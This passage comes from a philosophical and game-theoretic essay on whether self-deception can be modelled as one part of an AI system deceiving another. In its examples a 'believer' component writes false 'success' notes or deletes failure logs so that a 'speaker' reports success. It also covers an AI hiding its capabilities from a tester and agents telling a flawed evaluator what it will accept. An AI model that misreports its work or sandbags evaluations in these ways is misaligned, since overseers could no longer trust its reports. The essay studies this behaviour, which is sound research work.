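Suppose repairs succeed only four times in ten, so that the note matters. If the believer always wrote "success", the speaker would ignore it and report failure. The believer can do better by being accurate some of the time. In equilibrium, it writes "success" after every success and after two-thirds of failures, so a "success" note is right half the time. The speaker believes such a note half the time. In one run in five, the repair fails, the believer writes "success", and the speaker reports success, although it would have reported failure without the note.

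This case doesn't meet Ward and colleagues' formal definition of deception, although it looks like a better example. After a failure, the false note gives the believer an even chance of 2 points, and an accurate note gives it 1 point for certain, so the believer is indifferent between them. An accurate policy would be as good for the believer even without any guarantee about the report. By the letter of the definition, the believer therefore doesn't intend the report.

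That seems to be a fault in the definition, or at least an awkward consequence of it. But the example assumes that the speaker knows exactly how often the believer lies. Few victims of deception know this much, and a speaker that was wrong about the believer would be easier to deceive.

### The speaker misleads the believer

To model the misled believer, we can reverse the roles in the same game. The speaker sees the result of the repair and files a report. Later, the believer reads only that report and decides whether the repair worked. The speaker gets 2 points if the believer decides that it did (otherwise the system might, for example, reopen the task) and 1 point for an accurate report. The believer gets 1 point for being right. Because the payoffs are the same as before, the speaker always reports success, and it deceives the believer when the repair has failed.

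The mathematics is the same, but the interpretation is less natural because the believer, whose job is to take in evidence, has none except what the speaker tells it. The believer either never saw the result or no longer has access to it. A system that discards its logs and keeps its summaries might fit this description.

If the believer has good evidence of its own, the speaker loses most of its power. Suppose the believer also gets a reading of the result that is right with probability $q$. If the speaker always reports success, the report is worthless as evidence, and after a reading of "failure" the believer's credence that the repair worked is

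$$\frac{0.9(1-q)}{0.9(1-q)+0.1q}.$$

This probability is below one half when $q$ is above 0.9. If the reading is right 95% of the time, the probability is about 0.32, so the believer settles on failure regardless of what is in the report.

A believer could still go wrong by mistaking the system's own words for somebody else's. Suppose its credence that the repair worked is 0.6, and the speaker rounds this up to "success". If the believer later reads that report as coming from an independent witness who is right 80% of the time, its credence rises to about 0.86. If it reads the report again and counts it as a second independent witness, its credence rises to 0.96, even though the system has no new evidence about the repair.

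This is deception if the speaker wrote the sentence to have that effect, but the speaker may not have cared what the believer would conclude from it. Nash equilibrium can't easily describe such a believer, because a believer that understood the game would know where the sentence came from.

### What deception between the parts requires

In both versions of the game, deception requires four conditions: one part can causally affect the other, the two parts know different things, they want different things, and the deceived part would behave differently if it saw the fact. We can check each condition by removing it from the original game, in which nine out of ten repairs succeed.

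Without the path, the speaker can't read the note. The believer then has no reason to write a false one, so it writes accurate notes and earns its extra point. The speaker relies on the usual rate of success and reports success every time. After a failure, the note and the report disagree, as they would if the speaker were lying, but neither has deceived anyone.

Sahbane and colleagues used this idea to train agents that don't deceive. In one method, they removed the link from the signaller's action to the target's decision during training, so the signaller couldn't learn how to influence the target. The signaller learned the honest policy in the war game. The method failed in a second game, where the signaller could score only by helping or misleading the target about a number, because without influence it had nothing to learn from. Another method, *shielding*, kept the link and replaced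 any policy that a deception check flagged with a safe one. It produced the best honest policy in both games. Removing a link could also fail in a system with two parts. If the speaker depends on the believer's notes for everything it knows, cutting them off would prevent deception by leaving the speaker ignorant.

The difference in knowledge matters because a speaker that could read the log would report the result and ignore the note. But, as the faulty-instrument case showed, the formal definition requires the deceiver to know the truth only if the modeller also tests its belief at a decision like the backup.

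How different do their wants have to be? Let the believer get $g$ points for a report of success, 1 for an accurate note, and $a$ for an accurate report. If the speaker repeats the note, then after a failed repair a false note earns $g$ and an accurate one earns $1+a$. The believer deceives the speaker only if

$$g>1+a.$$

One part deceives the other only if the preference for good news is strong enough to outweigh both the penalty for writing a false note and any interest the believer has in the truth getting out.

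Suppose the believer and the speaker share every point they earn, but the user can tell when the speaker is knowingly saying something false. Both parts might then be better off if the speaker never learned of failures, because it would sound convincing when it reported success. The parts agree with each other, and the reason for the secrecy is a conflict between the system and the user.

Finally, a speaker that gets its point for reporting success regardless of the result is indifferent to the truth. It reports success whether or not it sees the log. Under the behavioural definition it has no belief about the repair, so the believer can't deceive it by giving it a false one.

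Meeting all four conditions still doesn't guarantee deception. The perverse convention meets them, and so does a believer whose $g$ is too small.

### Beliefs as subjective models

The behavioural definition gave odd results for the believer because it depends only on what an agent does. We can instead give each agent a *subjective model*, a causal model of the world as the agent takes it to be, and read the agent's beliefs from that model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues use such models to define honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They study how developers could train an AI system to report what it believes, including about things the developers can't check.

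Under their definition, an answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the agent's best guess. Write $M^A$ for the agent's subjective model and $o$ for what it observes when it answers. The answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest when, for every other possible answer $\hat y$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o).$$

Their example is a football referee who relies on his linesmen to say whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee follows them on one of their mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and makes the wrong call. He is honest too, but unlike the first referee, who was given wrong information, he errs because his model of the linesmen is wrong.

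The speaker in the note-and-report game resembles the trusting referee. Its model is correct and it gives success a probability of 0.9, so it honestly reports success even when the repair has failed.

To get a case like the suspicious referee, let the believer and the speaker read the same log of three failed tests. Both start out thinking that the repair worked with probability 0.8. In the believer's model, a log like this is sixteen times as likely after a failed repair as after a successful one, so its credence falls to

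$$\frac{0.8\times 1}{0.8\times 1+0.2\times 16}=0.2.$$

In the speaker's model, the tests are broken and there is no arrow from the repair to the test results, so the speaker's credence that the repair worked stays at 0.8. When the user asks whether the repair worked, "yes" is honest relative to the speaker's model but dishonest relative to the believer's.

The definition in Friedl and colleagues doesn't cover deception between parts of a system, because it refers to one agent, one decision and one subjective model. The speaker makes the decision, so if we treat it as the agent, its answer is honest and the believer's credence of 0.2 isn't used. If we treat the whole system as the agent, we need a single credence for it, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Averaging the two credences gives 0.5, which makes "yes" and "no" equally honest under the definition.

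The paper acknowledges a related gap. It assumes that whoever evaluates the agent's answers has the correct model of the world, whereas a fuller treatment would give the evaluator a subjective model as well. It leaves the case of several subjective models to future work.

The obvious repair is to assess honesty separately against the believer's model and the speaker's. This lets us describe the conflict inside the system without contradiction, and attribute a belief to the believer without needing a backup to reveal it. But it doesn't show whether one part deceived the other. The two credences would be 0.2 and 0.8 whether the speaker thinks the tests are broken because the believer arranged it or because of an accident in training.

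### A speaker that is wrong about the believer

Subjective models also let one part be wrong about the other. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), the family of models that includes causal games. In the extended version, each agent has its own model of the game and its own view of what the others believe.

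In one example, a human is testing whether an AI system is truthful about its capabilities, but the system thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. The human can see how capable the system is and will deploy it only if it tells the truth. The system thinks the human can't see this and will deploy it only if it appears weak. It therefore hides its high capabilities, and the human notices and refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the game as either of them understands it.

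The same approach makes the believer's deception of the speaker more convincing. Return to the version in which only four repairs in ten succeed, and suppose that the speaker wrongly thinks the believer cares about nothing except accurate notes. In the speaker's model the notes are always right, so it repeats them. The believer, which understands the speaker perfectly well, always writes "success". (Working upwards in this way, from the simplest picture one agent has of another, is roughly the method that Foxabbott and colleagues propose. They object that Nash equilibrium, applied to such games, can leave an agent expecting others to act irrationally for no reason.)

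The believer earns 2.4 points on average by always writing "success", compared with 1.8 for accurate notes. If the speaker were certain to report success anyway, accurate notes would earn 3.0, so the believer intends the false reports. It deceives the speaker in every failed run, which is now six runs in ten. This version meets the formal definition, and it also answers the objection that the note does nothing, because the speaker would have reported failure in each of those runs without the note.

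The speaker is right only 40% of the time when it relies on the notes, and would be right 60% of the time if it ignored them. It also expects 40% of the notes to read "success", but all of them do. A competent speaker should notice this mismatch.

### How long could a capable part stay wrong?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that, roughly, an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. They measure performance by *regret*, the expected score an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, swapping its values around, and any random mixture of such changes, and the agent knows which change has taken place. If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its policies are enough to reconstruct the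 true model. If its regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an experimenter leaves the repair alone with probability $q$ and otherwise forces it to fail. A speaker with no useful note should report success only while $0.9q$ is above one half. If it switches to reporting failure when $q$ drops below 5/9, the experimenter can infer, without asking it, that it gives an undisturbed repair a 0.9 chance of success.

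As Friedl and colleagues restate the theorem, an agent's subjective model comes arbitrarily close to the truth about the chance variables as the agent approaches full capability under such changes. The result has several assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision and has one utility variable, and the theorem takes its utility function as known.
- No single policy is best under every change. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything.
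- The decision affects the score directly, and not by changing something else in the environment that affects the score.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out some where the probabilities happen to be finely balanced.

The theorem gives no length of time. It tells us that a false model and good performance across all these changes can't go together, so the question becomes whether the speaker ever meets conditions in which its mistake costs it something. Let a fraction $p$ of repairs succeed, and let the believer always write "success". The credulous speaker is right with probability $p$, while the best policy is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Its regret is therefore

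$$\max(0,\ 1-2p).$$

At $p=0.4$ the regret is 0.2, and training the speaker for accuracy would push it towards a better model of the believer. At $p=0.9$ the regret is zero. Trusting the notes doesn't lower the speaker's score, so the same training wouldn't push it to stop, and it could keep its false picture of the believer indefinitely.

The theorem is also hard to apply to a system whose parts adapt to each other. To treat the speaker as the agent, we have to treat the believer as part of the speaker's environment, with a fixed rule for writing notes. A real believer might change its rule when the success rate changes. The believer's own decision also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because most of the note's score comes from changing what the speaker does.

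*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that last restriction. It also identifies conditions under which one capable agent is enough to reveal the causal model of an environment it shares with others. A workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, spells out some of these conditions. The capable agent's policies must be optimal, not just good, and the other agents' policies must be fixed and "faithful", which usually means that they depend on what those agents observe. A believer that writes "success" whatever result it sees does not have a faithful policy, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of note that the deception produces.

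A speaker may also mislead the believer unintentionally, because it doesn't know that the believer will later treat its reports as evidence. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal *myopic* agent, one that cares only about the immediate result of its action, doesn't need to learn how its actions change the world. A speaker scored on each report as it makes it could therefore do its job perfectly without knowing how the believer will use the report.

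All of this assumes that the speaker benefits from the truth. If an evaluator who makes mistakes scores it, the speaker benefits instead from saying what the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues show that if the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every fully capable agent will give the answers the evaluator thinks are right, even when it knows they are wrong. Greater capability would improve such a speaker's model of the world, but the speaker would still lie to the user, without any self-deception.

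Even a speaker that wants the truth and has a perfect model may be unable to find it. Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable enough agent's best guesses will always be right, but only if it is "in a position to correctly guess". This means that whatever it observes, one answer is the most likely, and that answer is almost certainly true. They show that this condition is equivalent to its observations determining the answer with probability 1. A speaker that reads "success" every time does not meet this condition. Even if it knows the believer's scores, that the notes are worthless, and that one repair in ten fails, its best guess will still be "success" in every run, including those where the repair failed. Greater capability can make the speaker less credulous, but it would need to see the log to catch the failures.

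## Do two agents resolve the paradoxes, or turn self-deception into deceiving someone else?

Giving the roles of deceiver and deceived to two agents easily removes both paradoxes, but it is then hard to explain why the result is still *self*-deception.

### What the split removes

The static paradox arises only when a single subject holds contradictory beliefs. If the believer knows that the repair failed while the speaker thinks it worked, neither is inconsistent. The split also handles the stronger version of the paradox, in which one person would have to both believe and not believe the same claim, because one agent can believe the claim while the other doesn't.

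The dynamic paradox was that a plan to deceive oneself should fail because one knows about it. With two agents, the believer has the plan, and the speaker need not know about it. When repairs usually work, as in the first note-and-report game, the plan can succeed even if the speaker knows about it, because the believer only has to hide the result of this particular repair. Secrecy matters when repairs usually fail, because a speaker who knew about the plan would ignore the notes.

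A victim of deception can be ignorant of the plan to deceive or of the fact being hidden, and ignorance of the fact is sometimes enough for the deception to work. These two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate in one undivided person. For example, someone who remembers why she is dwelling on one good day of sales will probably also remember the bad days.

### Is the victim still the self?

The standard complaint is that a two-agent model no longer describes self-deception. Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), objects that if one part of a mind misleads another, the self has not deceived itself, which the traditional definition requires. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, quote Mele's term for what such a model describes instead, "inter-homuncular deception" (a homunculus is a little person inside the head). They also quote Roy Sorensen's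 verdict that such a theory becomes coherent by trivialising the problem.

The formal version of the complaint is short. Write $D(X,Y,\varphi)$ for "X deceives Y about φ". For a single agent, $D(A,A,\varphi)$ never holds. Splitting a system $W$ into a believer $B$ and a speaker $S$ can give us $D(B,S,\varphi)$, but that is a fact about $B$ and $S$. To reach a conclusion about $W$ we need an extra rule, something like:

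> $W$ is self-deceived about φ if it has parts $X$ and $Y$ such that $D(X,Y,\varphi)$, *and $X$ and $Y$ together make up one self*.

Without the words in italics, a national economy would count as self-deceived every time one firm swindled another. Causal games have no notation for those words. Drawing a box around two agents doesn't change any policy or score.

### Sartre's censor

Jean-Paul Sartre raised an early form of this objection against Freud in *Being and Nothingness*. He described self-deception, or "bad faith", as a lie to oneself. An ordinary liar knows the truth and relies on the other person being unable to see into his mind. In bad faith there is no other person, but Freud's theory supplies one by dividing the mind and adding a censor that keeps unacceptable drives out of consciousness. Sartre replied that this leaves "a lie without a liar" and puts me in the same position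 towards my own unconscious as towards a stranger's.

He then argued that the censor doesn't even solve the problem. Freud had reported that patients resist as the analyst gets near the truth, by refusing to speak, giving fantastic accounts of their dreams or abandoning the treatment. Sartre asked which part of the patient was resisting:

1. Whatever resists must recognise that the analyst is getting close.
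2. It isn't the conscious ego, which can only guess at the unconscious from outside, as the analyst does, and which usually wanted the treatment.
3. It isn't the repressed drive, which is trying to get out.
4. So it is the censor, which lets hunger and thirst through but stops other drives, and must therefore know which are which.
5. All knowing involves awareness of knowing, so the censor is aware of the drive it represses.
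6. But it is aware of the drive precisely in order not to be aware of it, which is bad faith again.

We can model a censor as a causal game, devised for this reference, to see which steps hold. Nine repairs in ten succeed. The speaker reads the test log for itself and gets a point for an accurate report. A fraction $m$ of logs go missing by accident. The believer can remove any remaining log but loses half a point for doing so, and it gets 2 points whenever the speaker reports success.

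After a successful repair the believer has no reason to pay. After a failure, removing the log earns it 1.5 points instead of 0, provided that a speaker who finds no log reports success. If the believer removes the log of every failure, such a speaker's credence that the repair worked is

$$\frac{0.9m}{0.9m+0.1},$$

which is above one half when $m$ is above 1/9. If one log in five goes missing by accident, it is about 0.64. The believer can therefore hide every failure, because enough logs disappear innocently.

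This censor meets the formal definition of deception better than the believer that always writes "success" does. It removes the log because the repair failed, and would have left it alone if the repair had worked, so its behaviour shows that it knows the truth without a separate decision about a backup. If the speaker were certain to report success anyway, the believer would leave the log alone and keep its half point, so it removes the log in order to get that report.

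Sartre's fourth step holds up well here, since the censor has to tell failures from successes. His fifth step doesn't, because the game requires an information link from the result to the censor's decision but includes nothing that represents the censor's awareness of its own sorting. A spam filter sorts messages without being aware that it does so. Marraffa (2012), in *Remnants of Psychoanalysis*, notes that cognitive scientists now study mental representation without assuming consciousness, though he doesn't think Freud managed this. He takes Sartre's real complaint to be that Freud moves from persons to mechanisms, then has to treat the mechanisms as persons to make them work. Our game is somewhat open to that charge, because we gave the censor a score and assumed that it would act to increase that score.

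The sixth step fails for a different reason. The censor in the game has only one belief, which is accurate, and it hides the log from the speaker rather than from itself, so it isn't in bad faith. This also stops the regress that Sissela Bok feared, in which each deceiving self must in turn split into selves that deceive one another, but only because the censor is deceiving somebody else. Sartre's argument therefore works best as a dilemma in which the censor either hides the truth from itself, which leaves the original problem, or hides it from another agent, which is ordinary deception.

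Sartre also thought some people deceive themselves without a censor. He cites patients of the psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel who fiercely denied feeling sexual pleasure, although their husbands had seen signs of it. Some admitted thinking about the household accounts to avoid noticing it. They could hardly have done this without some idea of what they were avoiding, and a hidden second agent doesn't make their behaviour easier to understand.

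### Johnston's second person

Mark Johnston's objection is that the split asks us to believe too much about ordinary people. As Van Leeuwen quotes him, Davidson's approach, taken literally, "implausibly represents the self-deceiver as a victim of something like multiple-personality". Van Leeuwen also lists what a deceiving sub-system would need. Put together, they give this argument:

1. To deceive the main system, a sub-system needs the goal of deceiving it, a belief contrary to the one it spreads, a way to pass on information, and knowledge of what the main system already knows.
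2. Anything with all of these is close to being a second person.
3. Someone who contains a second person has something like multiple personality.
4. Ordinary self-deceivers have nothing of the kind.
5. So ordinary self-deception isn't the work of a deceiving sub-system.

The censor game gives a reason to doubt premise 2. The censor has a score to pursue, an accurate belief, control over the log and a policy suited to what the speaker knows. Yet its entire policy is "remove the log after a failure", which a programmer could write in one line.

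A one-line rule arguably doesn't deceive anyone. If storage improves so that only one log in twenty goes missing by accident, but the censor still removes the log of every failure, a missing log now usually means a failure. The speaker's credence in success drops to about 0.31, and the removals no longer mislead it. A fixed filter would still remove every failure log, whereas a deceiver would remove fewer. We have good reason to say that the censor is *aiming* at the speaker's ignorance only if it adapts in some such way, and the more ways it can adapt, the more it resembles Johnston's second person. Marraffa reports that Jon Elster made a similar point against David Pears, arguing that a sub-system that can weigh up different ways of satisfying the main system's wishes almost has to be conscious.

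Some philosophers accept that a mind can contain more than one agent. Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, argues that a self made of parts, with agency below awareness, removes the paradoxes, and that nobody can explain self-deception without a psychodynamic unconscious of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research suggesting that people flexibly pursue goals they are not conscious of, although the relevance of this research to self-deception is disputed.

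William Talbott requires any divisions in the mind to be "innocent", meaning that we already need them to explain behaviour that involves no self-deception. This requirement seems sensible. Krstić makes a sharper version of it, comparing the deceiving sub-system to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. An AI system could meet the requirement more easily than a person. The division is innocent if the system's designers built one component to assess logs and another to write reports, but not if a modeller divides the system only after noticing that its reports don't match its internal states.

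### How much division?

Philosophers who divide the mind disagree about how far to divide it. John King-Farlow compared a person to a large, loose committee whose members question, praise and deceive one another. Pears proposed a main system and a sub-system, with the sub-system built around the wish for the irrational belief and "organized like a person".

Davidson proposed a much weaker division of the mind. His self-deceiver has good evidence for an unwelcome truth, and the thought of that truth moves him to make himself believe the opposite. He keeps both beliefs, and the unwelcome one helps to sustain the welcome one. A boundary separates them, and he neither puts them together nor applies the rule that one should believe whatever all one's evidence best supports. Van Leeuwen counts Davidson among those who think that one part of the mind deceives another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia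 and Marraffa treat him as a moderate. Marraffa quotes Davidson as saying that we needn't suppose "two minds each somehow able to act like an independent agent", which supports the moderate reading.

A causal game with separate utilities resembles Pears's picture, because each agent has its own aims and chooses its own policy. It can also reproduce an odd feature of his sub-system, which Elster describes as a "quasi-altruistic" manipulator. (The model below and the one after it are this reference's own.) In the censor game, suppose the speaker gets 1 point for an accurate report and a smaller amount $w$ for reporting success, true or not. The censor's utility counts only the speaker's reward for reporting success, minus a penalty smaller than $w$ if it removes a log. After a failed repair, a speaker that had read the log would report failure and get 1 point. Without the log, it reports success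 and gets $w$. By removing the log, the censor satisfies the speaker's preference for reporting success but leaves it $1-w$ points worse off.

Davidson's picture looks more like one agent with a missing information link between two of its decisions, or one system with two subjective models. In the second case, the believer might trust the tests while the speaker thinks they are broken. But an agent that wants the same things throughout has no reason to keep itself ignorant of a fact, at least when nobody else is involved. This makes the two-agent model awkward to use, because a less divided system is more clearly one self, but its parts have less reason to deceive each other.

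An audience changes this, as in the earlier case where the two parts share every point and the user can spot a knowing lie. Suppose the two parts get 2 points when the user accepts a report of success, lose 1 when the user catches the speaker in a lie, and get nothing for reporting failure. The user trusts any report that isn't a knowing lie. After a failure, a speaker that has read the log does best by reporting the failure, which earns 0 points. A speaker that hasn't read the log reports success sincerely and earns 2. The believer therefore has a reason to keep the log from the speaker, and the speaker would agree to this if asked beforehand.

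The believer hides the log to secure both the speaker's report and the user's trust, and would leave the log alone only if both were guaranteed. According to an evolutionary theory by William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, people deceive themselves for much the same reason, because it helps them deceive others more convincingly.

This game combines Pears's deceiving part with something like Davidson's unified agent. Both parts maximise the same sum, so a modeller could equally describe them as one agent that makes two decisions and doesn't carry what it knows from one to the other. If we attribute beliefs to an agent at a particular decision, that agent has deceived itself, and we don't need an extra rule about parts. This seems to be the most convincing case of self-deception these games can provide, though it works only because there is an outsider to fool.

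### Believing one thing and avowing another

The closest ancestors of the believer and the speaker don't involve a deceiving agent at all. On Audi's view, as Baghramian and Nicholson explain it, what the self-deceiver does apart from her avowal points to the truth that she unconsciously believes. Amélie Rorty's Dr Androvna is a cancer specialist who says that she doesn't have cancer. But she draws up a detailed will, and writes unusually effusive letters that read like farewells. Audi would look to the will for what she believes and to the denial for what she avows. (Mele thinks the will could equally come from a belief that she *might* have cancer.)

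Georges Rey gave this distinction a computational form in "Toward a Computational Account of Akrasia and Self-Deception" (1988). He calls attitudes *central* if they combine with a person's preferences to produce her actions, and *avowed* if she would sincerely express them. A program could store the two separately without any agent in charge of either.

Turning these two stores into two agents changes the view, because what was only an avowal in a whole person becomes a belief in a smaller agent. Androvna avows something that she doesn't believe, and we can tell from what she does besides talk. A speaker that only decides what to report has no other behaviour that could show it doesn't believe its reports. If it reports that the repair worked, and would have reported failure had it seen the log, then under the behavioural definition it believes that the repair worked. So there are again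 two contrary beliefs, though each is now held by a different agent.

The gap between what a system believes and what it avows could also have a less interesting explanation. The speaker might know the truth and be insincere, or it might have no access to the believer and so be wrong about its own system when it tells the user "I believe the repair worked." Eric Funkhouser thinks that human self-deception is a mistake of this second kind, in which the self-deceiver falsely believes that she believes the welcome claim. On his view, Androvna is wrong about her own mind, but her actual belief about her health may be correct.

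Two experiments, proposed here, would distinguish between these explanations. Both start after the repair has failed and the speaker has reported success. In the first, the experimenter shows the speaker the log. In the second, the experimenter removes the believer's reward for good news and lets both parts adapt.

| Explanation | Speaker sees the log | Believer loses its reward for good news |
|---|---|---|
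| Speaker is insincere | Still reports success | Still reports success |
| Speaker has no access to the result | Reports failure | Still reports success |
| Believer is hiding the result | Reports failure | Reports failure |

A motive within the system produces the gap only in the last case. On Funkhouser's account, a failure of self-knowledge can also have a motive, so the same case may be both self-deception and a mistake about oneself. The case in the middle row is not self-deception, because the gap comes from a missing connection with no motive behind it.

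### Two departments of a company

Even if one part of a system hides the truth from another, we still need a reason to say that the system has deceived *itself*. A company is a useful test because its parts are certainly real and we often talk as though the whole had beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes accounts on which a group can believe something that most of its members don't, for instance because they have jointly committed to it as a body.

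Suppose a company's testing department finds that its pumps crack in frost. The department will lose its bonus if the pumps ship late, so it sends the press office a summary that reports no faults, and the press office tells customers in good faith that the pumps are safe. Now suppose the testers work for a supplier and the press office belongs to an unrelated shop. The messages and payoffs are the same, so the causal game is the same. Nobody would say that the supplier and the shop, taken together, had deceived themselves. Whatever makes the company's case different must therefore be something the game doesn't represent.

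The difference might be **shared control of action**, but that condition is too broad. Both departments' information is supposed to count in some of the company's decisions, such as whether to ship, while the supplier and the shop each decide for themselves. But a husband and wife may also control their household's spending together, and if he hides a gambling debt from her, he deceives her, but the household doesn't deceive itself.

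Shared responsibility looks more promising at first. A customer with a burst pipe can complain to the company, which can't excuse itself by blaming its testers. In Van Leeuwen's example, a politician named Jeff attacks an opponent using a credible but false report that his campaign manager has just given him. Only the manager is to blame. But if the manager often does this, and Jeff is dimly aware of it and never checks, then Jeff is to blame too. Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception resembles this second case, in which Jeff could have checked. By the same reasoning, a speaker that could have opened the log but didn't is a better candidate for self-deception than one that had no access to it.

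Still, responsibility can't make two parts one self. Employers answer for many of their employees' mistakes without becoming the same person as them. We also hold the company responsible as a unit largely because we already regard it as one. People would probably hold an AI system's developers responsible for both its parts, whether or not those parts made up a self.

**A benefit to the whole** doesn't settle whether a case is self-deception either. It would seem more like self-deception if the testers had hidden the cracks to save the company and not their bonus. But a jealous husband may convince himself, on thin evidence, that his faithful wife is having an affair, and it is far from obvious that he gains anything by it. Conversely, a government may keep its ambassador ignorant of a secret raid so that he can deny it convincingly. The government benefits from his false belief, but it isn't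 self-deceived.

In the ambassador's case, the government itself isn't misled. Its ministers know about the raid and act accordingly. By contrast, in Trivers's account of NASA before the Challenger disaster, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, the people who ran the organisation came to hold a false view. NASA as a whole had strong incentives to see the risk from the shuttle's O-ring seals as small. Its safety unit mishandled data suggesting that the seals were unsafe at certain temperatures. Some people inside NASA knew better, but the decision-makers discounted them and their evidence.

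This suggests a further condition, original to this reference, that the deceived part must be the one whose view determines how the whole acts on the matter. If the pump company's press office is wrong about the frost while its board quietly sets money aside for claims, the company is lying to its customers through an innocent spokesman. If the board is wrong and ships the pumps, saying that the company has deceived itself is much more natural.

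For the forty-test system, the condition favours the case that looked less natural as a model, in which the speaker misleads the believer. If the system deletes its backup as a result, its own report has misled it. If instead the believer misleads the speaker, and the system still acts on the truth by keeping its backup, the user is deceived but the system as a whole isn't. The condition also counts against Audi's and Rey's accounts, in which self-deceivers mostly act on the truth.

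The gambler and his wife remain a problem. They control their spending together, and if she buys a car because of what he told her, the deceived person has decided for the household. The difference may be that he would want to hide his debts from people whether or not he belonged to this household, whereas a testing department has a bonus to protect only because it is part of a company. If so, the two parts make one self only if the aims that put them in conflict come from their roles in the whole. A believer and a speaker that acquired their aims in a single training process would easily meet that condition. But judging where the aims came from goes well beyond the formal definition.

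### A deceiver with no parts

Krstić avoids the question by changing the definition of deception. On his account, a person deceives himself about something if a desire, emotion, interest or strategy leads him to behave in a way whose *function* in those circumstances is to mislead, and the behaviour does mislead him. The function of a behaviour is, roughly, the effect for which natural selection or a similar process has recently favoured it.

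Deception doesn't require an intention. Females of one genus of firefly copy the mating flash of another and eat the males that come to them. They deceive those males without knowing it. Krstić thinks that people can do the same to themselves. A man who fails at his job may notice that he feels better when he blames his boss, without noticing that he feels better *because* he has misled himself. He has no plan to hide and needn't also believe that his boss isn't to blame, so neither paradox arises, even though he is a single agent.

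For an AI system, the selection process would be training. Suppose the system writes optimistic summaries of its work and later relies on them. If training favoured this habit because a misled system went on to score better, perhaps by saving time on further checks, then the habit's function is to mislead and the system deceives itself. If training favoured it only because optimistic summaries are shorter, the system is just wrong. Developers could try to find out which explanation is right by retraining the system with the full log always visible at the later steps. The summaries could then no longer mislead it, so a habit that persisted must have had some other use.

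The drawback is that whether a program counts as self-deceived now depends on its history. Two programs could be identical in every line of code and every number, yet only one would be self-deceived, because the other had acquired its optimism by accident.

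## Have two-part models of self-deception been tested in people?

Psychologists have tested a two-part model of self-deception directly, and the results fit it fairly well. But most of the results also fit a one-part model, in which a person's wishes bias her judgement. Economists built the two-part models with the same kind of game theory used to model the believer and the speaker.

### One part acts and the other interprets

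Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, call an action *self-signalling* if someone does it to get good news about herself, even though the action can't make the news true. Someone who jogs in a heatwave gets slightly fitter, but she also gets evidence of her willpower, and that evidence may be most of the reward.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, extend this idea to self-deception and name the two parts the *actor* and the *interpreter*. The actor's choices depend on some characteristic, θ, that the person can't discover by introspection. The interpreter sees only the action, infers θ from it, and gives the actor a grade. The actor wants a good grade, while the interpreter wants only to grade correctly. The actor chooses the action $x$ with the highest total utility,

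$$V(x,\theta^\circ)=u(x,\theta^\circ)+\lambda\sum_\theta v(\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x).$$

Here $\theta^\circ$ is the true value of the characteristic and $u$ is the ordinary reward from the action. The second term is the grade, where $p(\theta\mid x)$ is the interpreter's conclusion, $v(\theta)$ is how welcome that conclusion would be, and $\lambda$ is how much the actor cares.

In self-deception, the hidden characteristic is the person's own reading of the evidence, her "deep belief". Her statement is her stated belief, and the interpreter's conclusion is the belief she experiences. The paper gives the example of a doctoral student who had nothing to show for some six years of work, but announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said she would never finish it, she threw her sherry in his face. Her announcement may have convinced her, or she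 may have known she was unlikely to finish and resented being told so.

In the model, self-deception can succeed or fail. If the interpreter takes statements at face value, it doesn't realise that the actor wants a good grade, and every attempt succeeds. If the interpreter does realise this, it discounts what the actor says. The student may still have to say that she will finish, because "I won't finish" would be entirely believable and she wants to avoid its effect. Her hopeful announcement then becomes a ritual that convinces nobody. The signaller who always defends in the war game is in the same position.

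The actor corresponds to the speaker and the interpreter to the believer, so here the speaker misleads the believer. That case looked unnatural earlier because the believer has no evidence of its own. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest a reason for this. A person working towards a distant goal has to reward herself along the way, and the part that gives the rewards is harder to corrupt if it judges her actions and can't see her feelings or intentions. The division would then be "innocent" in Talbott's sense, since it would exist to keep people working. This is a conjecture about evolution, which the experiment doesn't test.

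They also accept that their equations would describe two people just as well as one. Even so, the model doesn't always meet the formal definition of deception. (This application is this reference's own.) Suppose that a false announcement costs the student something, and that the interpreter can only relax or worry. In the ritual case, an interpreter that was worried to begin with stays worried, so nobody is deceived. In the face-value case it wrongly relaxes, and the result depends on the actor's policy:

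- If the actor would announce success however bad the evidence, it has no behavioural belief at that decision. It deceives the interpreter.
- If the actor would admit failure when the evidence was hopeless, but announces success on evidence that is merely poor, it acts as it would had it observed that she will finish. It therefore counts as *believing* that she will finish, and there is no deception.

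The second actor is probably closer to most self-deceivers, which is another sign that behavioural belief handles partial confidence badly.

### One self edits another's memory

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) divide a person into an earlier and a later self. Self 0 receives news about her ability, and Self 1 later decides whether to work on a project. Self 0 can, at some loss to herself, change the chance that Self 1 remembers bad news. Memories can be lost in this model, but Self 0 can't invent them.

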